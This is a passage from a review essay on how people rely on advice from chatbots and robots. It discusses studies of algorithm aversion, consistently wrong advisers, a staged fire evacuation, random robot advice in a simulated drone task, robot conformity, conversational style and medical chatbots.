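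People's willingness to follow a model also depends on whose judgement they would use instead. Logg and colleagues reused the materials of one of the aversion studies and asked 403 people to choose between a model's estimate and a human one. Participants preferred the model less strongly when the human estimate was their own than when it was a stranger's. In another of their experiments, 39 of 52 people chose to hear from an algorithm rather than from one other participant, but a random participant is a weak alternative. In older studies that compared a computer with a doctor or another expert, people gave more weight to the expert. That isn't necessarily prejudice, since a doctor may well have information that a program lacks.

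Some of the difference comes from the task. People have preferred friends' recommendations to a computer's for books, films and jokes, where the best choice depends on the person's own taste. The participants who were asked about songs and dates were predicting other people's verdicts, and those predictions could be right or wrong.

The two papers also involved different kinds of decision. Logg and colleagues mostly let people blend the advice with their own estimate. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to commit to one source for a whole series of forecasts. That is closer to delegating than to taking advice, so reluctance to hand over a decision may explain part of the aversion.

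In a 1999 experiment by Dijkstra, people still preferred an expert system's arguments on logic problems after they had seen it make mistakes.

### Advisers that are wrong every time

The statistical model in the aversion studies forecast well but made some visible errors. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines how people respond to a chat adviser that gives only bad advice.

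In the first three of the four experiments, students at a US university answered 30 questions, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. The researchers had chosen hard questions, mostly about physics or probability. One asked whether the Earth, if it shrank to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. In the first experiment the students got 49% right, about the same as if they had guessed.

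Each student then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" and answered them again. The adviser was the language model GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for whichever answer they assigned. The conversations averaged about six messages. The researchers warned students that the adviser might not always be correct, but did not say that they had told it to argue for a particular answer.

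On the first four questions, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. It agreed with the student's own first answer on two of the four. On the fifth question it always disagreed, and the researchers recorded how many students went over to its answer. Some students saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback. A few groups in the third experiment saw a bare hint such as "The correct answer is A" instead of a conversation. For the groups that had conversations, the share who adopted the adviser's answer on the fifth question was:

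| Fifth question | Feedback | Adviser right so far | Adviser right half the time | Adviser wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student was unsure (first experiment) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Student was unsure (second experiment) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Student was sure and right (third experiment) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Student was sure and right (third experiment) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

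Students who received feedback adjusted within a few conversations. In the first experiment, the share who gave in to the always-wrong adviser when it disagreed with them fell from 56% on the first question to 35% on the fourth. Both figures are imprecise because the group had only 37 students and the adviser disagreed with about half of them on any one question. The share rose again to 61% on the fifth question, probably because the researchers picked a question on which the student was very unsure.

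That is a poor result for people who had just seen the adviser fail all four times. When a question has only two answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the listener can choose the other answer. Four failures don't guarantee a fifth, but they give people no reason to replace their own answer with the adviser's.

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference to whether people followed its advice. In the second experiment, 89% followed an adviser that had always been wrong and 90% followed one that had always been right. The gap between 48% and 38% in the third experiment is small enough to be due to chance.

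Even without feedback, students could partly tell right advice from wrong. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first four questions of the second experiment, they accepted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. Yet rejecting a false answer did not make them trust the adviser less on the next question. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Even with feedback, students' behaviour did not match their opinion of the adviser. In the first experiment, they rated their likelihood of following the always-wrong adviser in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, although 61% had just followed it.

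In the third experiment, the adviser's answer to the fifth question was always wrong. Among students who had seen its perfect record confirmed, 67% gave up a correct answer to follow it. They may still have been reasoning well, since deferring can be a sensible policy even if it leads to a mistake on a particular question. Feedback had shown the adviser to be right four times out of four, while two of each student's own four confident answers had been wrong.

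The fourth experiment compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisers, who were other participants. The participants were adults recruited online, and all of them received feedback. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, 83% switched to the machine's answer and 50% to the human's. On the last question, 90% switched to the machine's answer if it had been right every time before, and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. People relied more on the machine than on a person at first, as in the earlier finding of algorithm appreciation, but mistakes reduced their reliance on the machine more, as in the earlier finding of algorithm aversion.

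However, the human advisers had no special knowledge, and on about half the questions they had to argue against their own answer. Even when their assigned answer was right, they made false statements in 35% of conversations. The experiment shows that people rely on a chatbot more than on a poorly informed stranger, but a comparison with a doctor or a teacher could give a different result.

Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in chatbots and then lose trust rather than gain it. The high starting point is well supported, but the claim that people gain little trust is less secure. In the third experiment, students who got feedback confirming the adviser's good record followed it more often than students who got no feedback on the same adviser (67% against 38%).

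Everyday users don't learn how good a machine is just by using it for a long time. They also have to find out whether its advice was right. A driver learns within the hour whether the route planner's estimate was accurate. Someone following a chatbot's diet advice may wait months for a result, and then can't separate the diet's effect from everything else that changed.

Feedback can also mislead. Dietvorst and colleagues gave their participants prompt and accurate feedback, and many still turned away from the machine, even though it forecast better. To learn the right lesson, people have to compare the machine's errors with those they would have made without it, which they can do only if they decide on their own answer before they ask.

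### Confidence

In all four experiments, people who were surer of their first answer were less likely to switch. When Jones and colleagues pooled the data, they found that this effect was stronger when the first answer was right. As confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the estimated chance of being talked out of a right answer fell from 82% to 60%, while the chance of switching from a wrong answer to the right one fell only from 83% to 77%. People who are confident and right often have knowledge that helps them spot a bad argument.

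This protection has limits. When people were 50% confident, the adviser was about as persuasive when it argued for a false answer as for a true one. People are also most likely to ask a chatbot about things they are unsure of. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy too, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The questions were unusually tricky, so the figure would be lower for everyday knowledge, but the finding supports Grundmann's warning about people who feel they know better.

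True answers had an advantage only when people could hear arguments. In the third experiment, students without feedback who saw a hint without arguments were no more likely to accept a true hint than a false one. A machine adviser that gives only an answer leaves the user much less to test, although the hints in the experiment also misled fewer people than the conversations did.

Confidence does not matter in every task. When people guessed a stranger's weight in the study by Logg and colleagues, their initial confidence had no detectable relation to how far they moved toward the advice. In another of their experiments, national security professionals who made forecasts regularly gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate. In the study by Jones and colleagues, students who rated themselves more expert in a subject were no harder to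 persuade, but those who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat harder. Students also agreed with the chatbot more in conversations where it flattered them, but the researchers did not vary flattery at random, so it may not be the cause.

### Mistakes that people recognise

Two machines can be equally accurate and make very different mistakes. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) studied how this affects people's reliance on a machine's advice, in experiments with 901 people. They first asked 305 people to judge whether a face belonged to someone over 21, whether a defendant would commit another crime, and whether people on a speed date wanted to meet again. This showed which cases people find easy or hard.

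The researchers then built three kinds of decision aid with equal accuracy. One made its mistakes on the cases most people get wrong, another on the cases most people get right, and the third at random. The other 596 participants each worked with one of these aids on 50 cases, giving an answer before and after its advice. They saw the correct answers for the first 25 cases.

When an aid disagreed with them, participants adopted its answer 43% of the time if it made human-like mistakes and 26% of the time if it made mistakes that people rarely make. They also thought the aid with human-like mistakes was more accurate, although it wasn't. People may overlook or excuse an error on a hard case more readily than an obvious error on an easy one.

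The aid with unfamiliar mistakes still changed more answers, roughly 15 in 100 compared with 11 for the human-like aid, because it disagreed with people's first answers more often (in about 57% of cases, against 26%). It also improved accuracy slightly more. It could have helped much more, because it was right on the cases that people find hard, but they often ignored its advice on them.

A less obvious drawback of the human-like aid is that people accept its wrong answers more often. According to the study's statistical model, people who at first disagreed with an aid switched to its wrong answers about 34% of the time if its mistakes were human-like, and about 12% of the time if they were not. They switched to its right answers 47% and 36% of the time, respectively. People are therefore quite good at rejecting advice that is wrong about something easy, but much worse at catching a machine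 that makes the same mistakes as they do. A chatbot trained on human writing could easily be such a machine.

### Base rates and distrust of people

A base rate is how common something is before considering the particular case, and many people neglect it. Von Felten and colleagues illustrate this with breast cancer screening for women over 40. Of 1,000 women, about 10 have cancer, and a test that detects 80% of cancers finds 8 of them. The test also wrongly flags 10% of the 990 healthy women, or 99 people. Only 8 of the 107 women who test positive, about 7%, have cancer. Someone who knows only that the test detects 80% of cancers will greatly overestimate the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. The same goes for an alert from a machine that looks for a rare emergency.

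Von Felten and colleagues tested what happens when a machine shares a person's bias. They asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with advice from a program. One version of the program had learned from balanced data, and another had learned from data with too many dengue cases and so favoured dengue. The skewed version made it harder for participants to rely on the advice appropriately, and its bias and their neglect of base rates reinforced each other. With the balanced version, their reliance improved over time. The size of these effects is uncertain because the sample was small and the patients were invented. But the result fits the findings on human-like mistakes, because a person who ignores how rare dengue is has little reason to object when a program diagnoses it too often.

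People may also turn to a machine because they distrust the humans they could ask. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, gave 55 Colombian students 30 situations, from finding out when someone invented the light bulb to wanting revenge, and had them choose whom to ask in each: an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. They chose an adult 35% of the time and the chatbot 28%. They chose the chatbot more often for factual questions and people more often for social and moral ones. Students who trusted priests, peers and adults less were more likely to choose the chatbot.

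The students never received any advice, so this study measures where people would turn for advice, not whether they would follow it. The finding is also a correlation in a small group of psychology and nursing students. If the pattern holds more widely, the people who rely most on a chatbot may be the least likely to check its answer with anyone else.

### What short experiments cannot show

The participants in these experiments had little at stake. Dietvorst and colleagues paid bonuses of up to $10, and Jones and colleagues paid nothing extra for right answers. Raees and Papangelis report that people are less likely to overrely when a right answer is worth much more to them than the effort of checking, so low stakes may exaggerate overreliance. But high stakes can also bring fear and time pressure, and the pilots who shut down a healthy engine in a simulator were experienced professionals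 responding to an apparent emergency. We therefore can't predict from these experiments what a frightened person will do when a machine tells her to call an ambulance.

These studies also provide little evidence about long-term use. Jones and colleagues ran all five conversations in one session and measured students' opinions straight after each one. Someone who talks to the same chatbot or doll every day for a year may become attached to it, learn its weak points or stop paying attention. Raees and Papangelis found that few studies track how reliance develops, and that nearly half of those they reviewed used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise.

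In judge-adviser studies, people must commit to an answer before they see the advice. In ordinary life, many people ask a machine because they have no answer yet, so the advice shapes their first opinion and there is no earlier one to compare it with. Committing to an answer first may also make people more stubborn, which would lead researchers to underestimate a machine's influence on those who ask with an open mind.

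Some questions have no agreed right answer. If a widow asks a chatbot whether to move in with her daughter, a researcher can record her initial answer, the chatbot's advice and her final decision, but cannot say whether following the advice was overreliance.

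## What a robot's body, voice and manner add

The participants in these experiments read the advice on a screen. A robot can also stand in a doorway, point down a corridor, turn its head towards the listener and speak. Any of this might make its advice more persuasive without making it more accurate. To measure the effect, researchers must keep the advice the same and change only the robot's body or manner. The best-known experiment with a physical robot did not make that comparison, but it put people under some of the pressure of an emergency.

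### A robot guide in a staged fire

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would follow a physical robot out of a burning building after seeing it make mistakes. The researchers recruited volunteers at Georgia Tech without telling them the study was about emergencies.

In Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. Once the door was closed, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was lit up in red and pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked a different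 way out, the doorway the volunteer had come in through.

The main experiment had 26 participants. According to *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a talk by Wagner, one of the experimenters, 13 had an efficient guide robot and 13 had a poor one, which went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before it reached the conference room. All 26 followed the robot to the back exit.

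That result is not very precise, because when 13 out of 13 people do something, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 75% to 100%. The poor guidance could therefore put off up to a quarter of people in general, and an experiment of this size might still miss it.

In follow-up tests with 16 more people, the robot failed in more obvious ways. Five people met a broken robot, five met an immobilised one, and six met one that gave wrong directions during the emergency, pointing to a dark room with furniture in the way. Several had watched the robot stop moving and heard an experimenter say it had broken down. In R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette said that 37 of all 42 participants followed the robot, 2 waited beside it for more instructions, and 3 left by the marked exit. Since the first 26 all followed, 11 of the 16 in the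 follow-up tests must have done so too.

The institute reports that people questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and that some still headed for the dark room. Groups of five or six are too small to show which kind of failure matters most, because even if all five people in a group follow the robot, the true share of people who would follow it could be just under half.

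### Whether the earlier mistakes should have counted

Georgia Tech's researchers were surprised that nobody trusted the robot less because of its earlier poor performance. But finding a conference room and pointing to a fire exit are different tasks, and Lee and See say trust should be specific to the function. A volunteer might reasonably have assumed that someone had tested the emergency function with special care, or that the robot was linked to the building's alarm system.

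The volunteers' main evidence for this was the label on the robot's side, which showed only what somebody intended the machine to do. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the experimenters' worry that people kept believing in the robot's stated purpose after seeing it fail.

Still, the familiar way out was not obviously safer, because it led back along the smoke-filled hallway. People also tend to leave a building by the door they entered, even when another exit is closer. Wagner connects this habit with crowding at exits and cites a 2003 nightclub fire that killed 100 people. A guide that persuaded people to use an unfamiliar exit would save lives if it were right. Following the robot to the back exit was therefore defensible, even for someone who had watched it drive in circles.

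Following a robot is much harder to defend when an experimenter has just called it broken, or when it points into a dark room behind furniture, because these are direct reasons to doubt its emergency guidance. The best evidence of overreliance therefore comes from the 16 people in the follow-ups, and the famous figure of 26 out of 26 adds little to it.

Some participants may not have believed in the fire. Wagner reports that they gave the emergency low scores for realism, though people also reported confusion. Few had noticed the exit sign, because they were focused on the robot. A volunteer who suspects the emergency is staged may follow the robot only because the researchers seem to want that.

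A later study avoided this problem by not telling people they were in an experiment. Booth and colleagues, whose 2017 work Wagner summarises, had a physical robot ask students to let it through a secure door, shortly after the university had warned them about security. When the robot had an excuse for coming in, 80% opened the door. In interviews afterwards, 15 people said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway. The robot was making a request rather than giving advice, but these 13 went along with it despite having thought of a good reason to refuse.

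The fire experiment cannot show what the robot's body contributed, because no group was guided by an illuminated arrow or a loudspeaker instead. In the Georgia Tech team's earlier computer simulations of evacuations, people did lose trust in a virtual robot that had made mistakes. The researchers suggest that the physical robot became an authority figure under time pressure. But the physical experiment also had real corridors, an alarm and smoke, so comparing it with the simulations cannot separate the effect of the robot's body from that of the emergency.

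People do not follow every physical robot. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) cites a simulated evacuation by another team in which only about 12% of evacuees followed a physical robot guide. In Wagner's own virtual experiment, more people followed a robot's guidance when it led them all the way to the exit than when robots stood at junctions and directed them from one to the next. He expects frightened people to react to a robot without considering how well it has performed, and he warns that laboratory results may not hold in a real emergency.

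Some engineers have since become more cautious about having robots lead evacuees. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) lists overtrust, legal liability and ethical concerns as reasons to have robots keep out of evacuees' way instead.

### Random advice from a humanoid

In the staged fire, nobody knew how often the robot's directions were right in general. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) removed that uncertainty in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* by making a robot's advice random.

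In their first experiment, 135 undergraduates took part in simulated drone flights over 12 sites. The researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. At each site, the students saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student had to say which symbol it had carried and how sure they were. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed, and the student answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile.

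The robot could not process the photographs. Its program made it agree on half the trials and disagree on the other half, whatever the right answer was. When it introduced itself, it said that it could analyse such images but could make mistakes, and it left the decisions to the student. The students never learned whether they had been right.

Students reversed their judgement in 58.3% of cases when the robot disagreed and kept their answer in 98.8% of cases when it agreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8% on the trials where the robot disagreed. The decision to fire or withdraw went against the student's first judgement in 61.9% of those trials.

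Accuracy fell to 53.8% only on the half of the trials where the robot disagreed. On the other half, the students hardly changed any answers, so their accuracy stayed close to 72%. Accuracy over all the trials was about 63%, so the random advice led each student to get roughly one fewer answer right in every 12 trials.

The students were selective about when they gave in. Those who stood by their answer after a disagreement had rated their initial confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed it. The students reversed wrong answers more readily than right ones. They were also more reluctant to reclassify allies as enemies than enemies as allies, which suggests they took the simulated killing seriously.

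Students who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed their answers more often. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that people changed their minds because they thought the robot was competent, not merely out of obedience. That is plausible, but the students rated the robot after the task, and someone who has just followed a robot has a motive to think well of it.

### What the rate of agreement reveals

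Holbrook and colleagues call this behaviour overtrust. Whether it was also unreasonable depends on what the students could have known. They had no feedback, but they could see how often the robot agreed with them, which is evidence about its accuracy.

Let *a* be the person's accuracy, *r* the robot's accuracy and *m* the share of cases in which they agree. With only two possible answers, they agree when both are right and when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, then

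*m* = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)

and solving for the robot's accuracy gives

*r* = (*m* + *a* − 1) ÷ (2*a* − 1).

For the students, *a* was about 0.72 and *m* was 0.5, so *r* = 0.22 ÷ 0.44 = 0.5, which means the robot was guessing. An agreement rate of exactly one half gives this answer whatever the person's own accuracy, unless she is guessing too. The formula then divides by zero, because how often the robot agrees with guesses doesn't depend on its accuracy.

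However, the students had only 12 trials. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have agreed with them in 67.6% of cases, or about 8 of the 12 trials instead of 6. That difference is too small to detect reliably, because the 90% robot would still agree on 6 or fewer trials about 16% of the time by chance. A student would need around 60 trials to have a good chance of telling the two robots apart.

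Suppose a student thinks the robot is either right 90% of the time or guessing, and starts out 80% sure that it is accurate. If it agrees with her in exactly six of 12 trials, that result is about 2.2 times as likely from a guessing robot as from an accurate one, so her confidence should fall, but only to about 64%. The robot's expected accuracy is then 0.64 × 90% + 0.36 × 50%, or about 76%, which is still better than her own 72%. It would be reasonable for her to side with it until the end.

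A student who started at 50% should instead have kept her own answers throughout, because the robot's expected accuracy would have been 70% at the outset and about 62% after the 12 trials. The dispute over whether the students were unreasonable is about how much confidence the robot deserved before the first trial.

The students had little basis for a high figure. The researchers presented the robot as a partner for the task, and it agreed with each student's answer on a single practice trial, but nobody showed the students a record of its accuracy. By Raz and Lange's standard, a machine with no known record is not an authority, and its advice deserves some weight at most. But the students also had no particular reason to suspect that a university laboratory had given them a partner that could not see.

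Many of them also seem to have underestimated themselves, and people who think they are nearly guessing will defer to almost any adviser that might be better. Their average initial confidence was 55 on a scale from 0 to 100, although they were right 72% of the time. The confidence ratings weren't probabilities, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. But in the second experiment, participants rated their own ability at the task 2.9 out of 5 and the robot's 3.8.

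The calculation assumes that the robot's errors are independent of the student's. If both tended to misjudge the same photographs, they would agree more often, and the formula would overstate the robot's accuracy. A user who counts how often a chatbot agrees with her has the same problem, since the chatbot may be wrong about the same things she is.

### Physical presence and humanlike behaviour

Holbrook and colleagues designed their first experiment to isolate the effect of a body. A life-size humanoid robot, 1.75 metres tall and standing two metres away, advised 66 of the students. The other 69 saw the same figure projected at the same height, with the same speech and gestures. The students rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent and more alive, but the researchers detected no difference in how far the two versions swayed the students' judgements, decisions to fire or confidence.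 The estimate is imprecise, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

In a 2011 experiment by Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues, a robot suggested odd actions, such as throwing books into the rubbish. According to Holbrook and colleagues, people complied more often when the robot was in the room than when they saw it on a screen. Other studies have also found physical robots more persuasive and appealing than virtual ones, but the findings are inconsistent.

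Holbrook and colleagues suggest that a body added little because their robot was already so humanlike on the screen. The difference between the tasks may also matter. Someone whom a robot asks to throw away a book knows the relevant facts and only has to decide whether to comply, and refusing may be more awkward when the robot is in the room. A student trying to remember a symbol lacks a fact, and the robot's physical presence is no evidence that it has that fact. If this is right, a body increases compliance with a robot's requests more than acceptance of its information. The students who opened a secure door fit this pattern, but none of these studies compared the two kinds of task directly.

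Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to a machine, or designing a machine to invite this. Holbrook and colleagues varied how anthropomorphic the robots were in their second experiment, in which 423 American adults did the drone task online. The robots were all virtual and again agreed or disagreed at random.

| Virtual robot | Participants | Reversals when it disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid that spoke, gestured and reacted to each choice | 146 | 67.9% |
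| Machine with cameras that spoke and reacted in the same words | 139 | 68.9% |
| The same machine, giving its verdicts in a text box without reacting | 138 | 65.1% |

A machine that spoke and reacted to participants' choices raised the reversal rate by three or four percentage points. Giving it a humanlike shape had no detectable further effect. This increase is small compared with the overall rate of 67.3%, which even the plainest machine nearly reached, but Holbrook and colleagues point out that a few points matter when many lives depend on such decisions. Participants rated the talking machine about as humanlike as the humanoid.

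In this experiment, accuracy on the trials with disagreement fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing. The 41.3% figure is hard to reconcile with the others, so the reversal rate of 67.3% is safer to rely on. If people had reversed that share of their answers regardless of whether they were right, their accuracy would have been about 45%, and it should have been higher still because they reversed wrong answers more readily than right ones.

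A face may matter more for other kinds of advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people judge a machine partly by whether its features suit the task. Classifying a photograph doesn't require a face, so a plain device with cameras may look just as qualified as a humanoid. A robot that advises on a negotiation or on what a friend meant by a remark might gain more from looking as if it understands people. This is a conjecture, because both of their experiments used the same visual task.

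A body can also help a robot communicate. Before the staged fire, the Georgia Tech team tested designs for the guide on 368 people, who saw virtual robots, real robots over a remote link or real robots in person. Movement alone was not enough to convey directions, but several arms made them easy to understand. The results were similar whether people saw the robots on a screen or in person.

How a robot behaves after a mistake can change what people think of it. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study in which a robot made an obvious error and then reacted with humanlike facial and vocal expressions. People found it more trustworthy than the same robot when it had made no error, apparently because the reaction made it seem aware of what had happened. In computer simulations of evacuations, the Georgia Tech team had a virtual robot apologize or promise to do better after it had guided people badly.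 Wagner reports that such statements could win back people's trust, but that they worked better at the moment of the emergency than straight after the mistake. A robot can easily apologize without correcting its map, so an apology alone gives people little more reason to follow it. A statement that the fault has been found and repaired is more relevant, if it is true.

### Two robots against one person

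In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several others, who secretly worked for him, had given an obviously wrong answer. Many went along with the group at least some of the time. Researchers have run similar experiments with robots, with mixed results. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025) lists two studies in which people conformed to a group of robots and two in which they did not. In another study, children conformed while adults resisted.

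Pusceddu and colleagues added a question about values. They seated 17 students and researchers at Ghent University, one at a time, between two Furhats, physical robot heads with projected faces. The participant looked at a set of pictures and chose which of two words described it better. The researchers had used an earlier survey to pick sets that both words fitted about equally well. Each robot then announced its choice, and the participant could change their answer.

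Between rounds, the robots described other pictures. One robot linked them to human experience, for instance by saying how wonderful it is to have someone who takes care of you, while the other kept to visual details such as pastel colours. Pusceddu and colleagues call the first robot value-aware, meaning that it seems to understand what matters to people and take it into account, though both robots followed a script. Afterwards, 14 of the 17 participants correctly identified the value-aware robot, and on average they rated it as more loyal.

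This did not make its opinions more influential. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Robots that disagreed with the first answer | Trials | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 87 | 0 (0%) |
| Only the value-aware robot | 106 | 3 (2.8%) |
| Only the other robot | 98 | 1 (1.0%) |
| Both | 66 | 15 (22.7%) |

Participants changed their answers far more often, and took longer to decide, when both robots disagreed with them than when only one did. When only one robot disagreed, the other had just supported the participant, so the vote was two to one in her favour. The result therefore doesn't show that one robot has almost no influence. The experiment had no trials with a single robot, and none with two people in the robots' places, so it doesn't show whether two robots are more persuasive than one robot on its own, or less persuasive than two humans.

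The 15 changes also came from at most 15 people, and possibly far fewer. The significance tests treated every trial as independent, which overstates the evidence if some participants are more easily swayed than others.

Both words suited the pictures, so none of the 15 changes was clearly a mistake, and a participant who switched may have noticed something new in the picture. The rate is well below the 58% in the drone experiment, where the question had a right answer and the robot claimed a relevant skill. That comparison is rough, but it agrees with earlier work that Pusceddu and colleagues cite, in which people trusted artificial agents more on analytical tasks than on social ones.

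As with two chatbots, agreement between two robots is extra evidence only if they reached their advice separately. Two independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time are right about 84% of the time when they agree on a yes-or-no question. If both robots run the same software on the same data, the figure stays at 70%, though seeing two bodies can easily give people the impression of two opinions.

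### A conversational style

A machine without a body also has a manner. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a chattier style makes people more likely to believe false health information. The adviser was software, and 477 adults took part online.

In the study that McVerry (2026) describes in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, participants thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. They chose a question from a list and received a reply containing false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. They then rated how credible the information was and how much they trusted the assistant.

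The assistant used a prepared script, so the researchers could vary its style while keeping the false claims the same. The conversational version added greetings and small talk, referred to details from earlier in the chat, and displayed its replies letter by letter as if someone were typing, according to the Russian newspaper Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026).

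People given the conversational version of the assistant trusted it more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to what they call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and don't detect emotions. The conversational style weakened this assumption, and people who held it less strongly trusted the assistant more. According to Век, the style did not make the assistant seem more accurate or objective.

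The researchers assigned the style at random, so we can reasonably say it changed how people saw the assistant. It is less certain that people's assumptions about machines affected their trust, because those assumptions were not assigned at random. People who see machines as less mechanical may trust them more for other reasons.

Participants who checked the information found it less credible. A cue alone that checking was possible made little difference. Of the 122 people who could choose whether to check, 61 did.

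The drone experiment and the health experiment both suggest that people trust a machine somewhat more when it reacts to them, in speech or in text, even if it has no humanlike body. But Holbrook and colleagues counted changed decisions, while Liao and Sundar collected ratings after one short scripted exchange and did not ask participants to choose a treatment. Someone who finds the claim about ginger slightly more credible in a friendly chat may still be very unlikely to refuse chemotherapy.

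## Health advice: what is lost between the machine and the patient

Finding a health claim credible is only one step between a symptom and a decision. The person describes a problem, and the machine may ask for details before it recommends something. The person then has to understand the recommendation and decide what to do. If each of these five stages independently goes well 90% of the time, all five go well only 59% of the time. The main studies that follow people through these stages used text chatbots rather than physical robots.

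### A model's score and its users' results

Adam Mahdi, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford compared how language models perform alone with how people perform when using them. Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) summarises the study, which appeared in *Nature Medicine*. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios about conditions such as a common cold, anaemia or gallstones. Participants had to identify the condition and choose what to do, such as calling an ambulance or contacting their general practitioner. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the ten scenarios directly to the models.

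| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose a correct course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either measure. In *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) go further and describe the chatbots as less helpful than search engines.

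Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* quotes Mahdi's explanation that the models have the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from them. That fits the first row of the table, where adding a person led to at least 60 fewer correct answers in every 100. It fits the second row less well, because adding a person led to about 12 more wrong choices in every 100 cases, while the models alone chose the wrong action in about 44. Even users who passed on every detail and followed every recommendation would have been wrong that often.

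Naming a condition and judging its urgency are different skills. A model can list gallstones correctly and still be wrong about whether the patient should go to hospital tonight. Someone can also rightly call an ambulance without knowing what is wrong. This may be why participants chose the right action more often than they identified the condition.

The participants were not ill, and the gap could be smaller or larger for real patients. A person in real pain can press on the sore spot, notice when it gets worse and answer questions that a written scenario leaves open, but may also be too frightened to describe it well. The three models came out in 2024 and newer ones have replaced them, so the percentages are not a guide to what people achieve with today's chatbots.

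### What the person reports and what the machine asks

The Oxford researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information. People without medical training don't know which details matter. Someone with a bad headache may not mention a stiff neck, which a doctor would ask about because the combination can be a sign of meningitis.

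A chatbot can also ask questions, but the user has to stay long enough to answer them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, gave patients at a Chinese hospital access to a medical chatbot before their appointments and analysed the conversations from 956 visits. Two thirds of the patients' messages described symptoms and asked what was causing them. The conversations contained only 1,192 exchanges of one message and one reply, so at most 236 conversations can have gone beyond a single exchange. At least three quarters therefore ended after the chatbot's first reply, and any question in it went unanswered.

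Google has built a system called AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) that questions patients before it offers a diagnosis. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested it with real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. AMIE runs on a general language model. During a conversation it keeps an updated summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing information, which it uses to choose its next question. Before it offers any diagnosis, it summarises what it has understood and invites the patient to correct it.

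Adults who had booked an urgent appointment chatted with the chatbot AMIE up to five days before it. Their doctors received the transcript and a summary. Of the 114 people who started the chat, 100 finished it, and 98 of those attended the appointment. Physicians who later reviewed the transcripts rated the history-taking favourably in most cases. They found the questions about past illnesses inadequate in two cases, about medicines in one and about family history in four.

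Even a system that asks thorough questions depends on someone identifying the right problem. The study excluded two people because they turned out to want help with something other than the complaint on their chart. One had a concern related to pregnancy, and the other had a mental health problem. A form that asked only about the complaint on the chart could easily have missed these problems.

### What the machine recommends

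AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases, placing it in the top three in 73 and first in 55. These figures are far higher than the 34.5% in the Oxford study, but they measure an earlier stage. Brodeur and colleagues scored the machine's list, while the Oxford study scored what people concluded after using a machine.

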